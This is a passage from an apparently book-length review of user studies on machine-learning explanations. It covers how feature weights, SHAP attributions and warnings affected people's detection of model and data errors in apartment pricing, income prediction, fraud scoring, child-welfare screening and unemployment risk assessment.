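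Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than those who did not (p = 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large). The average estimates of the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. Visible weights shortened the average distance from the model's price by about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, as calculated from the variance tables in the version published in 2021. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

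For the real apartment, the groups' estimates did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction. But people who saw the model's weights made larger errors relative to the sale price than those who did not. People with no model made the smallest errors, even though the model had helped with ordinary apartments.

The failure is striking because the researchers had used the same weights to find the flaw and design the traps, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues remark would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for places where the model might go wrong, whereas participants were trying to value one apartment and could use the weights for that too.

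An attribution chart might have drawn more attention to the bathrooms. Take the ten practice apartments as the comparison cases. They average 1.2 bathrooms and 902 square feet, which gives an average prediction of $1,062,000. For the invented apartment, the formula for a linear model then gives

bathrooms bar = 350,000 × (3 − 1.2) = +$630,000

floor-area bar = 1,000 × (726 − 902) = −$176,000

The long bar is next to the right feature, the number of bathrooms. But an apartment with four bedrooms and three bathrooms would get exactly the same bathrooms bar, even though three bathrooms would be unremarkable there. Three bathrooms are odd here because the apartment has only one bedroom, and the chart has no bar for that combination. In the two-feature version, it has no bar for the number of bedrooms either. Nobody in these experiments saw such a chart, so we don't know whether it would have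 helped.

### A replication and a disappearance

Because New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, the researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten for the second experiment, to bring them near the national median, and recruited 750 new participants. This time they predicted in advance that showing the model's weights would do harm. The prediction held for the three-bathroom apartment (p < 0.001), and the effect was larger than in the first experiment, at about a third of a standard deviation. For the two-bathroom apartment, the difference in how far participants' estimates were from the model's was again not significant, but people who saw the weights again made larger errors against the sale price.

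The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, was meant to measure more carefully how far people follow a model. An estimate near the prediction may come from someone who changed her mind or from someone who thought so all along. To separate the two, the researchers asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before they introduced the model, then showed its predictions and asked again. They calculated

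weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

which is 0 for a person who ignores the model and 1 for a person who adopts its figure. The average was 0.64 with two visible weights and 0.60 with eight hidden ones, again no significant difference. One further group saw the hidden eight-feature predictions under the label "Human Expert", and the label made no significant difference either.

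But the harm from visible weights did not recur. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't was almost exactly zero (p = 0.847). With about 800 people in the four main groups, an effect as large as the one in the second experiment should have shown up.

### Overload or anchoring

The researchers had two possible explanations. One was information overload, meaning that a screen full of weights might distract people from the apartment itself and keep them from noticing the third bathroom. In the third experiment, participants priced the apartment before seeing any weights, so they may have noticed the bathroom then.

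The other was anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own price while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Participants who saw two weights could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so the guess on their screen was high. Those who saw no weights apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low, so they had a lower number in view. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the participant's own first estimate.

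The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. It used only the two-feature version. Participants first saw five ordinary apartments. They then saw the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet and a stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, in random order with another ordinary apartment between them. For half the participants, a warning in red above each odd apartment pointed out its "unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asked them to take this into account in their predictions.

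| Average estimate | Weights visible, no warning | Weights hidden, no warning | Weights visible, warning | Weights hidden, warning | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m | $1.5m |
| Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m | $1.1m |

Without the warning, the harm returned for both apartments (p < 0.001 for each), at a little over a third of a standard deviation. Participants had made no guess of their own, so anchoring on one cannot be the whole cause, though it may have added to the effect in the earlier experiments.

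### What the warning changed

The warning lowered estimates in both groups, but more among people who saw the weights. Their average estimate fell by $160,000 for the larger apartment and $140,000 for the smaller one, compared with $50,000 and $80,000 among people who didn't see the weights. With the warning, the two groups' estimates no longer differed significantly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard this as support for the overload explanation. If seeing the weights had kept people from noticing the odd layout, a message pointing it out would correct that. But the message also told participants to act on the oddity, so the result fits other explanations too. Someone who had noticed all three bathrooms but accepted the model's price of $350,000 each would have had the same reason to lower her estimate. The researchers did not ask participants what they had noticed, and they acknowledge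 that large departures from the model's prediction do not show that people understood the mistake.

The small effect of the number of visible features counts against information overload as the explanation. If overload caused the harm, eight visible weights should have been clearly worse than two. On ordinary apartments they were worse, but the largest gap in price error was only about $16,000, or 1% of the average price. On the odd apartments, the number of features did not seem to matter much, so the researchers left the eight-feature version out of the fourth experiment. The harm in that experiment came from a screen that showed only two weights and one constant.

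A pilot for the third experiment suggests another cause. Participants priced each apartment, saw the model, and revised their price before going on to the next. Those shown two weights began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these participants were applying weights they had absorbed from earlier apartments. If so, they may have priced the third bathroom at $350,000 because they had adopted the model's rule, and would have less reason to find the result strange. This would also explain why the harm disappeared when people priced all the apartments before seeing the model. Belton and colleagues suggested something similar about people who know a lender's rule. The apartment experiments did not test the idea directly.

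Participants who saw the warning moved away from the model's figure, but not to an obviously sensible one. On average, they valued the larger apartment at $1.27 million, more than either of the two real apartments of similar size had sold for.

### Odd but true

As far as participants knew, no record in these experiments was false, and they could not check the records against a floor plan or with an owner. Their task was to recognize that the model was unreliable for this apartment and to use their own judgement. Finding a data error is a different task and calls for a different response. If a clerk had typed 3 for an apartment with one bathroom, correcting the entry would lower the two-feature prediction from $1,516,000 to $816,000, and the user could then rely on the model as usual. If the apartment really has three bathrooms, changing the entry would be a mistake, and running the model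 again would give the same bad prediction.

A warning about an unusual combination is the same in both situations. It can prompt the user to stop and look, but somebody then has to find out whether the value is correct. The experiments show that people lower their price when they see such a warning, but gave them no way to show whether they would check the record.

The case is also partly an input problem and partly a decision-logic error. The 2018 paper attributes the overpricing to the models' failure to account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. This fault in the rule has little effect for most apartments and becomes serious only when an input is unusual. A developer could repair the rule, but a user pricing a single unusual apartment needs to know that the fault matters there.

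The information useful for that purpose was about the data. The warning included no weights or attributions, and software could produce a similar one without using the price model, by checking how rare the combination of features is among past sales. The 2021 version proposes three ideas still to be tested: training a separate model to flag outliers, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until a user requests them.

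The fourth experiment gives an optimistic estimate of how well an automatic warning would work. It flagged only two apartments, and the model had badly overpriced both. A real detector would also flag unusual apartments that the model had priced correctly. Users who lowered their estimates for those would become less accurate, and users who saw many such warnings might start to ignore them. The participants were laypeople judging a handful of apartments in one short session, whereas an estate agent might have questioned the third bathroom even without a warning.

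### Later studies

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that, when predicting reoffending, participants agreed with wrong predictions less often if the cases came from outside the range of the model's training data. This is compatible with the apartment results because it compares familiar cases with unfamiliar ones, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared two displays of the same odd case. People may be warier of unusual cases and still lose some of that wariness when they see the weights. People working with the model only occasionally beat the model alone on unfamiliar cases of reoffending, by a small margin, and tended to do worse than it on familiar cases in every task.

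Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also used house prices, with 236 participants. One group saw feature-importance scores, one saw no explanation, and two saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the prediction to change. Compared with no explanation, the importance scores did not significantly improve price estimates (p = 0.163) or change how often people let the AI decide. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature significantly improved estimates and changed how often people let the AI decide, but the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another in their effect on estimates. With about 59 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the scores.

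This study did not examine unusual houses separately, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the three-bathroom result. In some trials, participants could see only seven of a house's ten features. Every group still left the decision to the AI more than half the time in those trials, and no explanation made a significant difference.

Another 2026 study, *Comparables XAI*, asked participants to think aloud while they estimated values with the help of comparables, which are similar cases whose real values are known. Some noticed that the AI had erred in the same direction on several comparables. One participant priced a house above the AI's prediction because its predictions for the similar houses had all been too low. These are remarks from individual sessions, not a measured effect, but they suggest a way to help users recognise that the model had overpriced the apartment in the first experiment.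 Participants in that experiment also priced the real two-bathroom apartment in the same session, but they never learned that the model had overshot its sale price by $541,000. Knowing this would have given them a concrete reason to distrust the model's $1.5 million estimate. The method depends on having similar cases, and there are fewer of these for more unusual apartments.

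## The missing-values studies: data filled in before the model sees it

A missing value filled in with an average usually looks ordinary but is wrong for almost everyone assigned it, unlike the three-bathroom apartment's value, which was odd but, as far as anyone knew, true. Applicant B's income in the loan example was filled in this way, and nothing in his chart gave him reason to suspect it. Someone who can look at a thousand cases together has a better chance of noticing the problem. Two groups of researchers have tested whether such people do, one with data scientists and the other with untrained crowd workers.

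### Eleven data scientists and a spike at 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they met at work. The interviews produced six themes, five of which concerned faults in the data, such as missing values, duplicate categories and redundant features. The researchers then planted these faults in a public set of American census records from 1994, which people use to practise predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. To imitate badly handled missing values, they changed the age to 38, the average in the data, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000.

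Eleven data scientists explored the altered records and a model trained on them. Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model, which computes its prediction by adding up one curve for each feature:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …

Each curve depends on only one feature, so software can draw it and show exactly what the model does with that feature. The nearest equivalent in SHAP is a scatter plot with a dot for each person, with recorded age on the horizontal axis and the attribution for age on the vertical axis. The planted fault made predictions jump at age 38.

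The researchers asked each participant about the relationship between age and income. They counted participants as having found the fault if they expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing, and four of the eleven met this generous standard. Three had doubts about the redundant features, two columns that both recorded education. Only one questioned a job category that appeared under three names.

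One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another found that averages in the data agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong, but the two had to agree because both came from the same altered ages. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

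Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models and again asking about age and income. About half, chosen at random, saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Few people in any group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. Only 5.6% could say accurately what the score on the axis meant in the chart that explained a single prediction.

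Some respondents did notice the spike. One wrote, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, with two months' experience of machine learning, attributed it to a boom that had favoured one particular group and worried that those people would grow older. That explanation was wrong, but noticing the spike might be enough in practice, because someone investigating the supposed boom would probably look at the ages.

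Because all these participants had some training, the study doesn't measure what non-expert users can do. It also had no group without an explanation tool, so we can't tell whether the tools helped the four who became suspicious. In the survey, people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that people with no experience may do worse.

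### How the filled-in ages made a spike

A made-up example shows where the spike comes from. In a group of 10,000 people, 2,500 are high earners. 250 people are 38 years old, and 75 of them (30%) are high earners. Replacing the ages of 10% of all high earners with 38 adds about 240 people to the 38-year-olds, all of them high earners. The 38-year-olds now number about 490, and 64% of them are high earners. There is no such increase at 37 or 39, so a model fitted to these records will treat the age of 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

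The spike appears because only high earners were missing their ages. If 10% of everybody had been missing them, about 975 people would have joined the 38-year-olds, and only a quarter of the newcomers would be high earners, so the share of high earners in the group would fall from 30% to 26%. An attribution plot would show a slight dip at most, even though one record in eight would contain the same age. A histogram of ages, which requires no model or attributions, would show a pile at 38 in either case. Attributions are a good way to find missing values only when the gaps are related to the outcome.

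Missing values do more damage when they are related to the outcome. For the high earners whose ages the researchers replaced with 38, the fault is in the input. But the model also learns a false rule about age 38 from this data and applies it to people who really are 38. Their ages are correct, so in their case the fault is a decision-logic error.

### A program in place of the participant

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, wanted a cheap way to learn whether an explanation contains the information needed for a task before paying people to attempt the task. They trained a second model, which they called an agent, to do the task in place of a participant.

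For the missing-values fault, the researchers draw a sample of the census records and plant the fault in it with a probability of one half. They train an income model on the sample, pick some of the people in it and compute an attribution for each. These people's recorded values, predictions and attributions form one example for the agent, labelled as having the fault or not. After training on as many as 1,000 examples, the agent classifies 250 new ones. Guessing would get about half of them right. If the agent does much better, the explanation contains usable information, though a person may still fail to see it.

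The table shows the agent's accuracy by the number of people whose attributions each example contained. The last column gives the accuracy of crowd workers who did the same task, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Agent, 1 person | Agent, 10 people | Agent, 100 people | Agent, 1,000 people | Crowd workers, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
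| Additive model | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Prediction only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

With SHAP or the additive model, the agent was nearly perfect when it had 100 people's attributions, but with one person's it did only about six or seven points better than an agent that had just the prediction.

A rough calculation explains most of this pattern. Chen and colleagues overwrote the ages of 30% of high earners, because this reproduced the plots in the original study better than the stated 10% did. In the round-number population above, about one record in ten would then contain the age 38. Imagine an agent that answers "fault" if it finds a 38-year-old with an outsized bar for age, and "no fault" otherwise. With n people to look at, its expected accuracy is

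accuracy = 1 − ½ × 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 55% for one person, 83% for ten and almost 100% for a hundred. The real agent's results with SHAP were 63%, 84% and 99.8%. So a small set of cases mostly fails for a simple reason, which is that it may not include anyone recorded as 38.

When the researchers reduced the fault to 10% of high earners, the agent's average accuracy with 1,000 people fell to 82% for SHAP and 75% for the additive model, and it varied widely between runs.

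LIME probably did badly because its default setting treats all the ages in a range alike, which would blend a spike at 38 with the ages around it. If Chen and colleagues kept the default, it would have removed most of the evidence before the agent or anyone else saw the explanations.

### What the crowd workers were looking for

The crowd study had 80 participants from the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 20 for each type of explanation. Each question showed a different AI system for predicting income, with one scatter plot per feature that combined the results for 1,000 people. Participants had to learn to predict whether the system had a "bug" or problem. The instructions included a sample plot for education but no description of what a bug would look like. Participants practised on 15 systems, with feedback after every few questions, and then judged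 15 more without feedback.

People who saw SHAP or the additive model did significantly better than people who saw LIME or only the predictions. The SHAP and additive-model groups did not differ significantly. This is evidence that feature attributions can help untrained people detect an input problem. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of attributions, because the prediction-only group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper does not explain why.

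An accuracy of 67% on yes-or-no questions is also lower than it sounds. If people either recognize the answer or toss a coin, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) / 2

where q is the share of questions on which they recognize it. For SHAP, q comes to about 35%. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, so some workers had probably learned to recognize the fault while others were guessing throughout.

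Workers could have succeeded without knowing that any ages were missing. An attentive worker would have learned from feedback during practice that the systems with a spike in the age plot were the faulty ones, and could then simply look for a spike. Workers also knew that faults were common and that every fault would show somewhere in the plots. An analyst opening a new dataset has no such examples to learn from, and the next fault may look quite different.

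Nobody tested whether the crowd workers would have found the fault without being told to look for one. The nearest comparison is the earlier study of data scientists, in which the researchers asked about age and income without suggesting that anything was wrong. Four of the eleven data scientists were credited with noticing the fault, but a participant could earn that credit by sounding confused, so Chen and colleagues' statement that four mentioned the missing values is too strong. If only four of eleven trained people expressed any doubt when a question pointed them to the right plot, untrained people with no question and no practice would probably do worse. The comparison is loose, though, because the planted fault may have been weaker for the data scientists.

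### Filled-in values at a Dutch insurer

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) encountered this kind of fault at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had a model that scored sick-leave policies for possible fraud, and the researchers built two dashboards to explain its scores to the fraud team. One ranked the features by their contribution to a score, and the other summarized the model's logic in a few rules.

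Some of the company's missing values had been filled in with numbers such as 9999. These stretched the histograms on the dashboards until the real trend was hard to see, and they distorted the rules. One condition for fraud was a period of sickness shorter than 50 years. Every real entry meets that condition, so it only separated policies with a recorded duration from those with a filled-in one.

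A filled-in value like 9999 is easier to recognize as wrong than an average. A fraud investigator doesn't need training in machine learning to see that a rule involving 50 years of sick leave is absurd. Yet when Collaris and colleagues presented their results to five fraud experts, they were very positive and liked the rules best. The three explanation techniques disagreed about which features mattered, but neither the fraud team nor the company's data scientists questioned them, even when the researchers provoked them to. The paper does not record whether anyone commented on the 50-year condition. With five experts and no comparison group, this evidence is anecdotal, though the experts knew their subject and had their own cases in front of them.

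### What one person can see

The people a model makes predictions about are in a weaker position than any of these users, because they normally see only the explanation for their own case. *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Plumb and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, states that nobody could identify the missing-values fault from a single case. That is true of the fault in the training data, but a person may still be able to find a false value in her own file, depending on what the explanation includes.

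If the census model has an age of 38 for a woman who is 55, a SHAP chart that compares her with a sample of other people would show a long positive bar for age, because the model has learned to associate 38 with a high income. Applicant B had no bar in the same situation because his lender's rule was sound. The woman will see the mistake at once if the chart prints the recorded age, but the bar alone would give her no reason to object.

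Printing the value works for age because people know their own age. It would work less well for an average monthly balance over three years, where people could mistake a plausible figure for the true one. A note that the system had filled in the value would help in both cases. Software has to find the gaps before it can fill them, so the information for such a note exists at imputation, but it is lost if the software stores only the completed record.

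The fault can also affect someone whose own record is correct. Suppose a lender lost the incomes of many borrowers who later defaulted and entered the average, £40,000, for each of them. Its next model would learn to treat an income of £40,000 as a sign of default. An applicant who really earns £40,000 would get a negative bar for income, check the figure and find it accurate. The false values are in other people's files, which he will never see. What-if queries might give him a clue if he thought to try both £39,000 and £41,000 and his score improved each time.

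### Features that the explainer removes

In all these cases, the value was missing from the record before the model ran. Attribution methods like LIME and SHAP also create gaps when they hide a feature to measure its contribution. They replace the feature with a substitute, such as an average, a black patch in a photograph or a placeholder word in a text. This doesn't change the record itself, but it can distort the explanation even when the record is accurate.

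Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study this problem, which researchers call missingness bias. In one of their examples, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, the model changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The model had learned from whole scans, and a scan covered in black patches is unlike any of them. An attribution method that relied on this result would credit the blacked-out regions with supporting the diagnosis. A doctor who saw those regions highlighted might suspect a fault in the scan or in the model's reasoning, when the attribution method had caused the effect.

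To measure the bias, researchers compare how often the model chooses each answer before and after the substitutions:

bias = Σ q × log(q / p)

where p is the share of original cases that receive a given answer, q is the share of altered cases that receive it, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. The result is zero if the shares stay the same. If a model found tumours in 50% of original scans and in 10% of altered ones, the bias would be about 0.37.

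The measure has a weakness, because some shift is reasonable. If 60% of patients are healthy, a doctor who could not see the scan would do best to answer "healthy" every time, and this policy would score 0.51. The brain scan is a better demonstration than the statistic because the evidence for the tumour was still there.

Sridhar and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and adding a small linear adjustment to its outputs, fitted to bring the prediction for an altered case closer to the prediction for the original. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest after the adjustment also preserved the original prediction better on their own. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting decision trees, has built-in handling for missing values, but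 this made the bias worse on two of the three medical tables.

The correction cannot repair a faulty record, because its target is the model's prediction for the recorded values. For the 55-year-old woman recorded as 38, it would at best explain more faithfully how the model treats a 38-year-old.

The two kinds of missing value can also interfere with each other. Suppose an explainer hides a person's age by substituting the average, and the average is 38, the same age as the spike in the altered census data. The model would give a man whose age is correctly recorded as 45 a much better chance of a high income with his age hidden than with it shown, so his chart would have a long negative bar for age. The woman of 55 would have no bar for age, because hiding her false 38 would replace it with another 38. Anyone who used the bars to decide which age to check would therefore check the man's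 correct age instead of the woman's false one.

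## Caseworkers with live systems: miscalculated inputs and displayed attributions

A model can also receive a false value when the stored record is correct. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-abuse hotline staff a computer-generated risk score, but a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs. Staff saw wrong scores for real families but could still look up the correct records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen, a test nobody could ethically have set up on purpose.

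### False zeros at a child-abuse hotline

Call workers decide whether a report of neglect or maltreatment needs an investigation. They hear the caller's account and can search hundreds of items in the county's records, including the family's criminal history and past contact with child welfare. The tool uses similar records to estimate the chance that the county will remove a child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again. It converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

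The fault was in the queries that fetched the inputs during a call. Some wrongly returned zero for counts and yes-or-no indicators, so a family with a long history could appear in the inputs as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores afterwards. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones, but some were far off. A few of the differences were unrelated to the fault, because the county's information about the adults in a case can change after the call.

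Workers' decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. Among families whose removal score should have been at least 18, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

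Workers compensated less for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. The researchers found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores that fell below the highest range. A worker can notice that a score is too low because something in the records conflicts with it, such as an earlier removal, but can recognize an inflated score only by finding nothing that would justify it.

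In a revised version with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call such decisions "corrective overrides". The term may suggest that workers knew the score was wrong, but the pattern could arise without that. Suppose that

chance of investigation = a + b × displayed score + c × seriousness of the known facts

and compare two families with the same displayed score, one of which has false zeros in its inputs. That family's real history is more serious, so workers will investigate it more often as long as c is positive, even if none of them ever doubts a score. The results show that staff went on using what they knew about the case. They don't show that anyone detected an input error.

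### Whether an attribution would have exposed the fault

The Allegheny tool displayed only a score, without attributions or input values. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen this information, which implies that they hadn't discovered it from the scores. But the researchers also suggest that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped consulting the original records, in which case they would have missed more of the families at risk.

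The linear formula from the loan example gives some idea of what workers would have seen. Suppose each earlier report about a family adds one point to its score, and the average family has two reports. If a family has six but the model receives zero, the bar for earlier reports is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2 instead of +4. The chart would then show the absence of earlier reports as a reason for low risk, and a worker who had just read about six of them would have a good chance of noticing.

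False zeros for rare events would be much harder to see. Suppose 5% of families have a certain serious event on record, and it adds 10 points to the score. A family with a false zero gets a bar of 10 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.5 instead of +9.5. The error lowers the family's score by 10 points, but the bar is very short because having no such event is close to the average. A chart that listed only the longest bars would probably omit the event. The six inputs that De-Arteaga and colleagues identified as most often wrong were all yes-or-no indicators, so this problem could well have arisen in Allegheny.

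### Sibyl: attributions for child-welfare screeners

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gave attributions to people who screen reports of child abuse. The researchers worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. In a practice session with the score alone, the screeners tended to ignore it when they disagreed with it, and one team commented, "wish we knew how we got to the score".

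Sibyl's main page was a table of the model's inputs. Each row had a short description, the recorded value if there was one to show, and a SHAP bar that was red if the input raised the risk and blue if it lowered it. The original version listed more than 400 inputs, which participants found far too many, so the researchers cut the default list to ten. They also labelled the inputs "risk factors" and "protective factors", the terms screeners already used when discussing cases.

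In the main test, 13 screeners had seven cases each to judge, though not all finished, and explained what made them trust the model more or less. They called the SHAP table helpful in 92% of their case analyses and a page for what-if queries helpful in 16%. A separate group of 12 data scientists and social scientists with no child welfare experience relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of their analyses, compared with 16% for the screeners.

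Screeners mostly used the table to see which facts contributed to a score and whether these fitted their own view of the family. The researchers analysed 53 answers about trust, of which 41 gave reasons for trusting the model and 12 for distrusting it. The most common reason for trust, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's intuition, and another three answers said the same of the explanation. Three of the 12 answers expressing distrust mentioned an important fact that the model had not considered, such as that the case was one for the police.

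Zytek and colleagues thought people might use the explanations to correct errors in the model's logic, but they saw no evidence of this. They suggest this was because screeners had too little time, analysed each case themselves and treated the score as an extra flag, and dismissed the score entirely when they thought it was wrong. The test was weak for this purpose because it was small and did not measure whether decisions were correct.

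Two remarks do concern input problems. One participant objected that a missing date of birth for two parents appeared as a long blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective". The gap was visible because the model had an input that recorded whether the date was missing, whereas a filled-in average would have hidden it. But the participant was objecting to the bar's direction and didn't suggest finding out the dates.

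The other remark came from a screener who trusted the model less because of "discrepancies between the info in the referral and the info provided by the tool". The study's design may have caused these discrepancies. To protect privacy, the researchers had combined real callers' accounts with artificially generated input values, so the two could contradict each other. Some screeners therefore faced something very like an input error, and at least one noticed. But the researchers were not testing for this, so we can't tell how many contradictions went unnoticed.

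### A later trial without attributions

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a score of this kind in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random selection of the 4,681 children in the trial, the teams that decided whether to investigate could see the score. Workers knew what kinds of information went into the model and could look up nearly all of it, but received no explanation of why a score was high or low. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, and a combined measure of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

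The teams achieved this without simply following the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to facts the model lacked, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Workers also knew that the model did not use the current allegation. Their training had included the example of a child with no history of contact but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whose case the law required them to investigate whatever the score. Knowing which facts a model omits may be enough for a professional who has those facts at hand. However, no group in the trial received attributions, so the results cannot show whether attributions would have helped further or hindered the workers.

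### Counsellors and the college degree

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor had to assess their risk of still being out of work a year later. A model based on 95 features first rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep or change the rating. At three randomly chosen job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values. For a high rating, these were the six that had raised the risk most. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the score.

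The researchers wanted to know what happens when SHAP shows a feature affecting the risk rating in a direction that seems wrong to counsellors. They inferred the counsellors' beliefs from the centres without SHAP rather than asking about them. At those centres, the model and the counsellors clearly disagreed on only one feature, college education. The model tended to rate people with a college education as higher risk, while the counsellors tended to lower these people's ratings.

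The main analysis covers 5,728 people whom the model rated as high risk. An assessment counted as correct if it matched what later happened to the person. When college education was not among the six features, assessments at the SHAP centres were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than at the other centres. When it was among the six, the gap was 10.4 points larger, with a standard error of 3.0.

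Wan and colleagues propose that this happened because the display drew counsellors' attention to the disagreement. For example, a counsellor who believes that graduates find work easily might see "college education" listed as a reason for high risk, give it too much weight and pay less attention to the rest of the file. Dealing with the conflict also takes mental effort. The experiment did not measure attention, so this remains a hypothesis, but most of the loss came from cases where counsellors changed the rating.

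The published coefficients also suggest that the counsellors' belief about graduates was somewhat useful. At the centres without SHAP, a decision to lower a high rating was correct about 27 points more often when college education was among the top six features than when it wasn't. At the SHAP centres, the difference was only about 5 points. (Wan and colleagues do not report these two figures, which are sums of their coefficients.) Counsellors who saw no explanation apparently lowered the ratings of the right graduates fairly often. Those who saw SHAP may have overlooked other facts, as the researchers propose, or they may have responded to the display by also lowering ratings when there was less reason to.

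The experiment included only six centres, so the results are less certain than one might expect from 5,728 cases. For example, graduates near the SHAP centres may have had more trouble finding work once the pandemic began, which would have made lowering their ratings a mistake. But then keeping a high rating should also have been right more often, and the results show no such gain.

The experiment involved no known input errors; as far as anyone knew, the people listed as graduates had degrees. It is still relevant because anyone who searches a chart for errors has to rely on noticing bars that look surprising. In the pneumonia example, a bar that pointed the wrong way for asthma revealed a dangerous rule, but here a bar that seemed to point the wrong way led counsellors to worse decisions. If the service had listed a degree for someone who never went to college, the counsellor would have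 seen the same surprising bar and might have disputed the rule without asking about the degree.

Unsurprising bars carry the opposite risk. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) found that counsellors became relatively more confident in their final assessment when SHAP listed features they themselves considered important. They could become more confident in the same way even when the entry for such a feature is false.

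### Eight versions of SHAP and 3,735 reviews

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which version of the Shapley value people see. The versions differ in what they substitute for a feature whose value is hidden. Thirty-seven participants reviewed cases from five datasets on maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. For each case, they chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and a few sentences based on the chart. They could also look up the recorded values and compare them with the usual range.

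The table shows how the odds of a correct decision and of a higher confidence rating changed compared with no explanation. A value of 1 means no change.

| What replaces a hidden feature | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Any value in its range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Values from other cases, kept together | 0.76 | 1.11 |
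| Values from other cases, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Values from cases that share the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases within a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 |

None of the effects on accuracy was statistically significant, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with the version that draws on cases with the same known features could be anywhere from about 73% to 85%, given the published standard error. The same version multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 1.58, which would raise a 40% share of "strong" ratings to about 51%.

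Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence, but by the published standard errors, the increase is distinguishable from chance for four of the eight versions. One of those four raised people's confidence even though it replaces hidden features with their averages, which would hide a filled-in value like Applicant B's.

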